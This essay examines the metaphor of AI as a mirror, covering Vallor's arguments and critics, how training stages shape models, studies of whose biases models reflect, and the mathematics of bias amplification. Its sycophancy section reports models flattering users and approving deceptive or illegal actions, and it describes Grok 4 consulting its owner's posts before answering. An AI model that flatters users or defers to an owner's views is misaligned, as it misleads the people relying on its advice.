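# AI as a mirror: reflection, distortion and intent in systems trained on human data

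## What does it mean to call AI a mirror?

The mirror is a common metaphor for artificial intelligence (AI). People who use it mean that an AI system reproduces the knowledge, habits and prejudices of the people who produced its data and wrote its code. Usually they also mean that the system has no desires of its own. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Mishra and Henriksen, 2026) collects dozens of other metaphors for AI, from "calculator for words" to oracle and golem, and argues that each one hides some features of the technology while it brings out others.

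In The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (9 November 2026), Hugues Bersini, a professor of computer science at the Université libre de Bruxelles, calls AI "a reflection of our humanity" because people produce its data and write its algorithms. He was answering Patrick Charlier, director of Unia, Belgium's public anti-discrimination body, who had told a broadcaster in June 2026 that "artificial intelligence can be racist". Bersini argues that racism involves taking a position or having negative feelings towards foreigners, and that AI "has neither feelings nor intentions". He also thinks that calling the software racist lets its developers avoid responsibility.

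The two men could agree about what the systems do. In one of the newspaper's examples, an AI assistant offers safety advice because a user mentions being with an Algerian or Lebanese person. Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, describes similar behaviour in Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears after a search. In August 2026 users typed "I am alone with" followed by a nationality. When the companion was Indian or Chinese, the summary suggested moving at once to a crowded public place and calling an emergency contact if the user felt in danger. Presumably Charlier would call such an answer "racist" and Bersini would call it a "reflection".

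The Associated Press takes a position similar to Bersini's denial that AI has intentions. It now instructs journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand", as Ford reports in *What should AI be to us?* (2026).

The image of the machine as a mirror is much older than these systems. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, which Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, counts as the first chatbot. ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, swapped "I" for "you" and "my" for "your", and returned the result as a question or a prompt, much as a therapist restates what a patient has just said. It had no store of human writing, so it reflected only the person using it. Weizenbaum became a lasting critic of treating computers as brains and brains as computers, and wrote that a metaphor "enslaves the mind that has no other metaphors to call on".

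By the 2010s the argument had moved to systems that drew on records of whole populations. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph failed far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Commentators often explained both findings by saying that the systems mirrored an unequal society. This explanation fits the second finding less well than it seems to, because a program that fails on dark-skinned women because its makers collected few pictures of them is not copying anyone's opinion of those women.

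### Vallor's mirror and its critics

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and former AI ethicist at Google, has developed the metaphor at the greatest length, in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) and in related talks and interviews. She applies it only to systems that learn from large amounts of human-made data, above all large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. This limit is sensible because "AI" also covers quite different technologies, such as programs that calculate the shapes of proteins (Bender, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

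In her inaugural lecture, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, Vallor matches the parts of a mirror to the parts of a model. The polished glass corresponds to the learning algorithm, the instructions that determine how the model changes as it takes in data. The light corresponds to the data, and the image in the glass to the output a user receives. Because light does not change ordinary glass, she illustrates training by asking her listeners to imagine a mirror whose surface alters slightly under light and reflects better the more light strikes it.

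She then argues that, just as the face in the bathroom mirror has no warmth or depth and a reflected flame does not burn, "a reflection of a mind is not a mind". AI tools, she told New Humanist (2024), are "mathematical mirrors of our minds". As evidence, she cited a variant of an old puzzle in which a traveller must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong pair alone together. Researchers had asked language models a trivial version, in which only one goat has to cross by boat, and even the latest models proposed a string of pointless return trips. Vallor said that mirroring common patterns "is all that these systems ever do". The result is decent evidence that the models of 2024 relied on the familiar puzzle. It does not show that mirroring is all such systems ever do, since a later model may stop making the mistake, and people too sometimes answer the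 question they expected to hear.

The flame comparison does not settle much either. A copied flame gives no heat, but a copied proof still proves its theorem, and the comparison does not show which of the two a mind resembles. Vallor has a separate reason for her view: she takes thinking to be a kind of experience. Thinking without experience, she says in Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror* (2024), "is like water without the hydrogen". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, disagrees, holding that people understand language in much the same way as the models do. Vallor does not rule out machine minds in principle, but she denies that anyone is building them now.

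Vallor's mirror also distorts, which people who repeat the saying tend to leave out. She writes that mirrors "magnify, occlude, and distort what is captured in their frame", a passage quoted in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, a review of her book. In the lecture, she shows pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced for the prompt "CEO" and compares them to a funhouse mirror that reflects a world in which women have never run companies. Two years before the book came out, she warned in the abstract of a talk, also titled *The AI Mirror*, that the metaphor can give the "misleading and dangerous impression" that AI merely captures and replicates humanity. She also makes a claim about novelty, that such a mirror can reflect only the past.

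Among the book's reviewers, Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror*, objects most directly to the inference that AI is mindless because it reflects human data. He calls language models "highly intelligent" and likens them to organisms, which also adjust their behaviour in response to feedback and which natural selection shaped without a designer. Vallor argues that AI stands outside what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, the shared practice of justifying what one says and asking others to do the same. Hudson replies that justifying what one says "sounds distinctively like something LLMs can do". He also offers ELIZA as a precedent because its users felt heard and understood. ELIZA is a poor precedent because it produced that feeling largely by swapping pronouns, so the feeling cannot be the test. His point about justification is harder to dismiss. Vallor's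 answer, which she gave to Nautilus, is that a model makes up its explanation after the fact and did not use that reasoning to reach its answer. This is a claim about mechanism, which researchers can check by looking inside a model.

Other reviewers accept the mirror metaphor but dispute how Vallor uses it. Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, observes that if AI is a mirror, it is one of many devices people have long used to study themselves, such as memoirs, rituals and historical fiction, and that the book says little about this use. He also expects people to stop confusing the reflection with a person. Photographs convinced Arthur Conan Doyle that the Cottingley fairies were real, but the public has since learned what a photograph can and cannot prove. Fernandez points out that a language model reflects a whole society rather than the single face in a hand mirror, so a user may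 learn more about other people. *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, in Comment, objects that Vallor at one point calls human beings "machines of a biological sort", which blurs the contrast between person and reflection that her argument needs.

In *The AI Mirror*, Smith and Bakiner (2025) mention a more general doubt, that the analogy may not achieve all that Vallor intends. They note that the book uses many different mirrors. Narcissus falls in love with his reflection, the Roman figure of Prudence studies the past in a mirror, and Lewis Carroll's Alice walks through one. An image this flexible can support almost any conclusion, so it helps to ask exactly what someone asserts when they call AI a mirror.

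### Three claims in one saying

Calling AI a mirror usually combines three claims. The origin claim is that a model's behaviour comes from people, either from what they wrote, drew and recorded or from the choices of those who built the system. The fidelity claim is that the model copies those people faithfully, so that its leanings match theirs in direction and size. The no-intent claim is that the model, as a copy, never does one thing rather than another because of the outcome it will lead to.

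Read broadly, the origin claim could hardly be false. In a line that Smith and Bakiner quote, Vallor writes that "All technologies are mirrors", because all of them extend human values into the built world. The claim becomes informative when it is that a particular behaviour, such as the warning about Indian companions, could be traced to something people put in.

An output can only be faithful relative to some baseline. The AI Overview might match the tone of web pages about a nationality and still misrepresent both the actual danger and what most people believe about it. A bias in this sense is a systematic deviation from a stated standard, so the same output can be biased by one standard but not by another.

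Bersini denies that AI has either feelings or intentions, but the two are different. In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) uses the mirror metaphor to argue against claims of machine consciousness. Language models are trained on diaries, fiction and psychotherapy, so when one produces a moving sentence about the fear of deletion, it doesn't follow that anyone is afraid. This argument is about experience. Whether a system selects its actions by their results is a separate question, and one could hold that it does but feels nothing.

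None of the three claims implies either of the others. A caricaturist takes every line from the sitter but enlarges the nose to get a laugh, so the origin claim is true of the drawing, while fidelity and the absence of intent are both false. A chess program that learns only by playing against itself, without human games, may arrive at openings that masters have favoured for centuries. Its play then matches human play without having come from it. If intent requires only that a system choose its moves because they lead to a win, the program has intent too, and only fidelity is true. A language model before any training, when its internal numbers are still random, produces gibberish that neither resembles nor comes from anything people have written. The model is not aiming at anything, so only the absence of intent is true.

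The claims that AI merely repeats us and that it cannot have intentions each need a separate argument, beyond the fact that it learned from us. Children learn their language and many of their prejudices from other people, and nobody infers that they have no intentions.

### How a language model is made

How plausible the three claims are depends a good deal on the stage of a model's training. Developers usually build a language model in several stages, first training it to copy examples and later rewarding it for answers that please a rater or pass a test.

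The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts an enormous body of human text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program computes a penalty, called the loss, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The program then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text.

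A short calculation shows why this procedure aims at a faithful copy. Suppose that in the training text the words "the nurse said that" lead on to "she" 70 percent of the time and to "he" 30 percent of the time (invented figures). Let q be the probability that the model gives to "she". The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the average loss is

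L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

A model that matches the text, with q = 0.7, has an average loss of 0.611. If it exaggerates the stereotype and sets q at 0.9, the loss rises to 0.765. If it evens things out and sets q at 0.5, the loss is 0.693, which is also worse. The minimum lies exactly at 0.7. The same holds for any number of possible tokens, because the average loss always splits into two parts:

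L = H(p) + D(p‖q).

Here p stands for the proportions in the data and q for the model's probabilities. H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Prediction loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, and training penalises probabilities that are too high or too low.

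This is what training pushes a model toward, but a real model falls short of it because the same weights have to handle billions of different contexts and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. The model is also trained to match the text, which may not match the world. For example, the share of "she" in sentences about nurses may differ from the share of women in nursing.

Vallor's self-polishing glass describes pretraining fairly well. But a base model only continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well produce another one. Developers therefore usually then train it on example answers, written by people or other models, using the same next-token loss. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model is still copying, but from a much smaller set of texts that the developers have chosen.

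Nothing in a mirror corresponds to preference training, which usually comes next. In its standard form, human raters compare pairs of answers and mark the one they like better. A second model learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the base model. This changes the goal, so a model that reproduced the whole mix of answers people give would now score worse than one that always gave the favoured kind.

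One of Vallor's own examples shows how this can reduce fidelity. In her lecture, she recounts that Google tuned an image generator to correct for its biases, and the generator then portrayed Nazis as racially diverse. No archive contains such pictures, but the origin claim still holds because people caused the error by choosing the correction.

Many developers add a further stage, training on checked results. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of software, and an automatic test marks each one as right or wrong. The training program then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. People set the problems and design the test, and the model starts from what it learned from human text, but the solution that passes may be one that no person has written. The procedure never compares that solution with a human one, so only success at the task determines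 what the model becomes more likely to do. This makes the question of aims more pressing here than in pretraining.

The text a user reads also depends on sampling, which doesn't change the model's weights. The model outputs only probabilities for the next token, and a separate program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how closely the picks follow the probabilities. At a temperature of one, if the model has learned the nurse sentence perfectly, the program picks "she" about seven times in ten. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so it prints "she" every time, and a user who sees only the output can't tell that the model gave "he" a three in ten chance.

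## Whose intelligence and prejudices does a model reflect?

The "our" in Bersini's phrase "our humanity" covers groups that have little to do with one another. Most of the people who wrote the training text had no idea that anyone would train a model on it. A much smaller group, the raters and developers, decided what kind of answer the model should give. Users also supply part of the input, so some of what they get back may be their own. The origin claim becomes testable once it is narrowed to one of these groups, and researchers have looked for the influence of each.

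### The people who wrote the text

The best-known evidence that prejudice passes from text into software predates today's chatbots. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They used embeddings from GloVe, a program that had counted which words occur near each other in 840 billion tokens of web text. GloVe gives each word 300 numbers, chosen so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so "rose" should be closer to "tulip" than to "invoice".

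The researchers wanted to know whether these lists contain the associations that psychologists find in people. In the Implicit Association Test, participants sort words as fast as they can. They are usually quicker when flowers go with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than with the opposite pairing, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of association. Embeddings have no reaction times, so Caliskan and her co-authors used the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is higher the more alike the lists are. For each word w they calculated

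s(w) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words.

The effect size d is the gap between two groups of words, divided by how much the words vary:

d = (average s of flowers − average s of insects) / standard deviation of s across all these words.

By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. Flowers lay closer to pleasant words than insects did, with a d of 1.50. First names typical of white Americans lay closer to the pleasant words than those typical of Black Americans did (1.41), and male names lay closer to words about careers and female names to words about family (1.81). Every stereotype the researchers tested came out in the same direction as in people. The human scores on these three tests were 1.35, 1.17 and 0.72. These come from reaction times, while the software's scores come from differences among a handful of words, so the two scales are not comparable,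 and the gap on the third test does not show that the software exaggerated that stereotype.

The same numbers also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of an occupation's name to female terms had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States in 2015, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post about an early draft, Narayanan wrote that algorithms have no good way of telling prejudices from facts. An accurate association can still produce a bad result. Princeton University's *Biased bots* gives the example of Google Translate, which at the time translated two Turkish sentences with the same gender-neutral pronoun as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse".

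It is less clear that embeddings reflect what the writers believed. In a comment on Narayanan's post, Harald Korneliussen pointed out that an article attacking the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it, because the words appear close together. Language models process whole passages and can separate a claim from its denial much better than embeddings can, but they still learn from villains' speeches and quoted insults as well as from what authors sincerely think.

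The people who wrote the training text are also an unrepresentative sample of humanity. In their 2016 draft of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan suspected that the web text was "disproportionately American". For *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on matters such as religion, family and trust, to OpenAI's GPT and compared its answers with those of people in dozens of countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70). This pattern could come from the web's writers or from OpenAI's later training, and the comparison does not separate the two.

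In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six training datasets behind three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used other language models to classify the English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents took a political side. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in every pretraining dataset, and by a factor of 4.5 to 6.3 in the two smaller datasets that OLMo's developers used after pretraining.

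Ceron and colleagues then compared the training text's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' responses to 239 statements from European voting guides. The correlation averaged 0.88, and it was already above 0.9 for OLMo's base model. This fits the idea that the slant comes from the people who wrote the web, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only eight issues. The positions in the different pretraining datasets also correlate with each other at 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that changing the text would change the models' responses.

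### Raters and developers

Raters usually work from the developer's guidelines, so their influence is hard to separate from the developer's. Researchers can look for the combined influence by comparing models from different companies and countries. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported.

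The researchers asked the model to describe a person, for example Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They used this indirect method because answers to direct questions about opinions change with the wording. They had also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union, so they could average the ratings by position.

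American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings than the American ones mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people who stood for equality and minority rights, while Grok 1.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to those who stood for national sovereignty and central authority.

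The study's title claims more than this. Buyl and colleagues did not measure what anyone at these companies believes, and they write that they did not aim to identify causes. The same model also gave different ratings in different languages, which points to the people who wrote the training text, since the developer is the same in every language. Companies also select their training text, so a difference between two companies' models may have nothing to do with raters.

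Comparing each model with its own base version gets closer to an answer. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* for seven fairly small models from American, French and Chinese developers. They gave the models descriptions of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. To cancel out the effects of wording, they swapped the countries' roles and also asked which side had acted less justifiably. Their score is the logarithm of the odds that the model picks a given country, so zero means no preference.

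China's score in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 rose during later training from −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The lean extended even to invented countries, with Qwen rating "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest.

In six of the seven models, later training moved China's score in the direction the developer's home country would suggest, up for Chinese companies and down for Western ones. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. When the researchers let Qwen write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its score fell to 0.84 and its final choices split almost evenly. They cannot say whether Alibaba intended the lean or produced it by accident while training for something else.

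Bladon and Bent trace geopolitical bias to later training, while Ceron and colleagues found political positions already present in most base models. Both could be right. The web contains many arguments about welfare and migration for a model to copy, but no stock answer to a question about an imaginary border incident. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model may have leanings that a forced choice between two letters does not reveal.

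Telling a model to be neutral only partly corrects such a lean. An instruction to do so roughly halved Qwen's preference for China. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* that simple prompts did little to stop models from favouring one country's account of a disputed historical event.

The influence of a single owner became visible in July 2025, when users noticed, within days of Grok 4's release, that xAI's model sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning included a search of X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt, the text that a developer places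 before every conversation. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it had looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. The company then changed the prompt.

This could happen without Musk's opinion being in the training data or the weights. If he had posted something different that morning, Grok's answer could have changed without any new training. The origin claim is true of that answer in an unusually literal sense, but the answer reflected the company's owner.

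### Users

In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2023), Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, suggested that a model's apparent intelligence may mirror that of its interviewer. He compared interviews that had led to opposite conclusions. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, asked the company's LaMDA model about its feelings and concluded that it was sentient. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put absurd questions to GPT-3, received absurd answers and concluded that it understood nothing. In the test that Alan Turing devised in 1950, a human judge tries to tell from a written conversation whether the other party is a machine, but if Sejnowski is right, the conversation tests the human.

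One of the proposal's two ideas is that a model returns its user's views and expectations. Researchers can measure this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, for whatever they would normally ask one, and the students made 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave these conversations, or short profiles drawn from them, to five models from 2025 and asked the models for advice on personal conflicts. Another model judged whether the advice ever told the user that they were in the wrong.

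A profile of the user raised agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference to GPT 5.1. In Llama 4 Scout, agreement rose by 15 percent even when the earlier conversation was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user, so some of the increase does not reflect any particular person.

Political views gave a better test of mirroring. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain political topics and had the students rate how well each explanation matched their own outlook. The match improved only when the model could infer the student's politics from the conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini did this at least fairly accurately for 71 percent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 percent. Even then, ratings rose by only a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

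In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people. The models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did, even when the actions involved deception or were illegal, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026). Flattering answers also made participants less willing to take responsibility or make up after a quarrel, yet participants preferred and trusted these answers more. Training on human preferences probably encourages flattery, since raters like agreement too.

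These results are evidence against treating a model as a sample of human opinion, because a random stranger would have disagreed with the user more often. They only partly support Sejnowski, because a model that tells nearly everyone they were right reflects how people like to see themselves and reveals little about the particular person asking. The difference between GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also suggests that how much a model mirrors its user depends partly on the developer.

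Sejnowski's other idea, that the intelligence itself is the user's, is harder to defend. A pupil who cannot do calculus can ask a model for help and receive correct calculus, which must have come from somewhere else. Cleverer users may well get cleverer answers, since a precise question tends to get a better reply from anyone, but neither study tested this.

### A view from somewhere

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, reject both the idea that a model combines the perspectives of all its contributors and the idea that those perspectives cancel out. They borrow the term "positionality" from feminist philosophy, where it means that what people know and say depends on where they stand in society. They write that developers present their models as speaking from nowhere, as neutral instruments with perhaps a little bias left to remove. Another author,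 Neuman, holds that models speak from something closer to everywhere, because they represent many social identities without inhabiting any one of them.

Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that a model's output reflects a particular standpoint. Even if the world's texts did contain all of human culture, a developer chooses which of them to train on, which raters to hire and what to write in the specification. Another company may then add its own system prompt, and the user steers the conversation. Murray-Rust and colleagues call the result "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". If they are right, it is wrong to say that a model reflects "humanity".

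For each of these layers, they distinguish who made it, what the makers intended and what it does. The distinction matters because a layer can do things its makers didn't intend. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful content, but the filter also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

They anticipate the objection that a model cannot have a standpoint because it has no life and answers to nobody. They reply that users treat its output as speech and often believe it more than they should, so it is worth asking where that speech comes from, whatever the model is. They also admit some unease about applying an idea that marginalised people developed for themselves to corporate products. They defend this by using the idea, which originally explained why some speakers get too little credit, to explain why chatbots get too much.

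Their case against the word "bias" is less convincing. They argue that bias has to be measured against a standard, and that general use of a language model doesn't supply one. This seems right for a poem or a summary of a political dispute. But the evidence on flattery compares models with what human respondents said about the same behaviour, and the figure of 49 percent would mean nothing without that standard. Positionality is useful alongside such comparisons, but it is a poor replacement for them.

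A model's position can also shift from one conversation to the next. In Bladon and Bent's test, the French model Mistral scored France at −1.46 in English and +0.45 in French, although the English figure is unreliable because the model seldom gave either of the permitted answers. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which prompt framing explained about 90 percent of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. It therefore makes more sense to describe a model's position in a given language, with given instructions and a given user, than to assign the model a single position.

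Outsiders can seldom tell which layer a particular answer came from. Ceron and colleagues could follow political content from pretraining into later training for only one family of models, OLMo 3, because its developers had released the data for both stages. Buyl and colleagues could not explain the differences between their 19 models because they had too little information about how most of them were made. Bladon and Bent could not tell which step of later training had changed Qwen.

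## How can training make a small bias large?

Several ordinary steps in building and using a model can turn a slight majority in its training data into a near certainty in its answers. Pretraining alone should keep a slight lean slight, because it pushes the model to match its data. Developers usually have good reasons for taking the steps that can amplify it.

Suppose the answer to some question is A in 60 percent of the relevant training data and B in the other 40 percent, and the model has learned this split exactly. The model's odds of answering A rather than B are then 1.5 to 1.

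### Always choosing the likeliest answer

At a temperature of zero, the sampling program prints A every time, so 60 percent becomes 100 percent without any change to the model.

A model is right most often if it always picks the most likely answer. If A is correct in 60 percent of cases and B in the rest, and the model can't tell the cases apart, always guessing A is right 60 percent of the time. Guessing A and B in their true proportions is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. A developer who rewards only accuracy therefore rewards the model for exaggerating a 60 percent majority into 100 percent of its answers.

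A low temperature above zero has the same effect by degrees. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 this means squaring:

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69 percent.

At a temperature of T = 0.1, the model produces A 98 percent of the time. Temperatures above one make the probabilities more equal, and at T = 2 the share of A falls to 55 percent.

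Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) gave the first clear demonstration that a trained system exaggerates its data, in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained an image-recognition program on photographs labeled with an activity and whether a man or a woman was doing it. Women were the cooks in 67 percent of the training photographs of cooking. On new photographs from the same collection, the program labeled the cook as a woman 84 percent of the time. (The abstract gives the gap between women and men, which grew from 33 to 68 percentage points.) For "serving", the share of women rose from about 60 percent in the training photographs to 88 percent in the program's predictions.

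Unlike a model guessing blindly between A and B, this program had a photograph to work from. But some photographs show a cook from behind or only a pair of hands, and for those the best guess is a woman, because most of the cooks are women. If half the cooking photographs were unclear in this way and the program got the other half right, it would report women in about 84 percent of all the cooking photographs, which matches the observed figure. Zhao and colleagues did not count the unclear photographs, so this only illustrates how the exaggeration could arise.

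The lean also grew more for cooking than for most activities. The average increase across all activities was 5 percentage points, and the lean grew for fewer than half of them.

### Which way the bias runs

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, define bias amplification as a model making the biases in its training data worse when it is applied to new cases. They point out that this can happen in two directions. A program might be too quick to report cooking because it sees a woman, or too quick to report a woman because it sees cooking. For the first direction they calculate

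Δ = P(program reports cooking | woman) − P(cooking | woman),

and for the other they swap the activity and the person. They reverse the sign where the data lean the other way, so a positive result always means that the program has strengthened an existing association.

The distinction changed the interpretation of one of Zhao and colleagues' results. In COCO, a second collection of photographs they had used, 70 percent of the people pictured with keyboards were men, but in the program's output the figure was 83 percent. The figure rose because the program too often labeled a person as a man when there was a keyboard in the picture, even though it reported keyboards too rarely in photographs of men.

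Wang and Russakovsky also noticed that the program labelled 75.6 percent of the people in COCO as men, when the true figure was 71.2 percent. They moved the cut-off score for "man" until the totals matched, and the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction, which keeps the predicted ratio for each object near its ratio in the training data, had only reduced it to 0.021. So nearly all of the measured amplification in COCO depended on an adjustable cut-off.

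The measured amplification also depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, then compared the same outputs with three baselines. Amplification was 0.137 relative to an equal use of "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to the pronouns in Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 relative to American employment statistics. The negative figure means that the model's associations were weaker than those in the workforce.

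A system can be unfair without amplifying bias. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, showed almost no amplification in Wang and Russakovsky's analysis, although its false alarms fell unequally on Black and white defendants. Its predictions matched arrest records that were already skewed.

### Easy cues

A program may fall back on the majority when the answer is uncertain, but that doesn't explain why it would rely on a person's sex or race when the picture contains better evidence.

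Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied this with groups that had no real connection to the task. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They randomly labeled half the categories "positive" and half "negative", and trained neural networks to tell the two apart. They also inverted some of the images, using inversion to represent a social group. To create a 60/40 lean, for example, they could invert 60 percent of the negative images and 40 percent of the positive ones. A network could then do better than chance by checking only whether an image was inverted.

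When the data had no bias, the networks had nothing to exaggerate. They exaggerated the bias at every intermediate level, and the effect generally grew with the bias until the bias was nearly total.

The way the exaggeration changed during training suggests its cause. Inversion is easy to detect, and the networks learned it early because it was the fastest way to reduce their loss. At that stage they did well on images that fitted the pattern and badly on the exceptions, so they heavily exaggerated the bias. As they learned to recognise the objects, the exaggeration shrank, though it rose slightly again at the end. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the networks had to detect inversion and the object type served as the group. This time the networks understated the bias early in training.

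The most direct test used blended photographs. One image determined the correct label, another determined the group, and the researchers varied how visible each was. The networks exaggerated the bias in the training data when the group image was much clearer, and understated it when the label image was clearer. This is good evidence that easy cues matter, because the researchers could change the visibility without changing the bias in the data. It also suggests why networks so often exaggerate biases involving sex in photographs of people, since a person's sex is usually easier to see than what they are holding.

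Very small and very large networks both exaggerated the bias more than those in between. The very small ones probably could learn little beyond the easy cue, while the very large ones perhaps had room to learn both cues and used the group to become more confident. Overconfidence and exaggeration rose together among the larger networks, but the overall relationship was weak. More training data reduced the exaggeration once the collection was reasonably large. On very small collections the networks exaggerated less, presumably because they had not yet learned the bias. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot have since found that noisy labels increase amplification.

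These experiments all used image tasks with two possible answers, so they don't establish that language models behave the same way. Hall and colleagues offer their explanations for the effects of size as conjectures.

### When raters disagree

A language model can exaggerate a bias even at a temperature of one, because preference training changes the probabilities themselves. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculated the size of this effect in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

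Suppose that a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. The reward model, which learns to predict their choices, gives each answer a score r. The usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The reward model fits the raters best when the difference in scores is ln(p/(1 − p)). For a 60/40 split this is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

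The developers then adjust the language model to maximise

average score − β × D(π‖π₀).

Here π₀ stands for the model's probabilities before this training and π for its probabilities afterwards. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between π and π₀, and β sets how strongly the penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point. The best possible solution makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives

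π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

If the model starts out giving A and B equal probabilities, only the last factor matters. At β = 0.1, that factor is the raters' odds raised to the tenth power. A 60/40 split in favor of A has odds of 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, so the model gives A about 98 percent of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

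| Raters who prefer A | Model's share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Mathematically, β changes the raters' split in the same way that temperature changes the model's probabilities, and a temperature of 0.1 also turned 60 percent into 98. At these settings, the penalty is too small to prevent this. Moving from 50 to 98 percent A raises the average score by about 0.20 and adds a penalty of only about 0.06.

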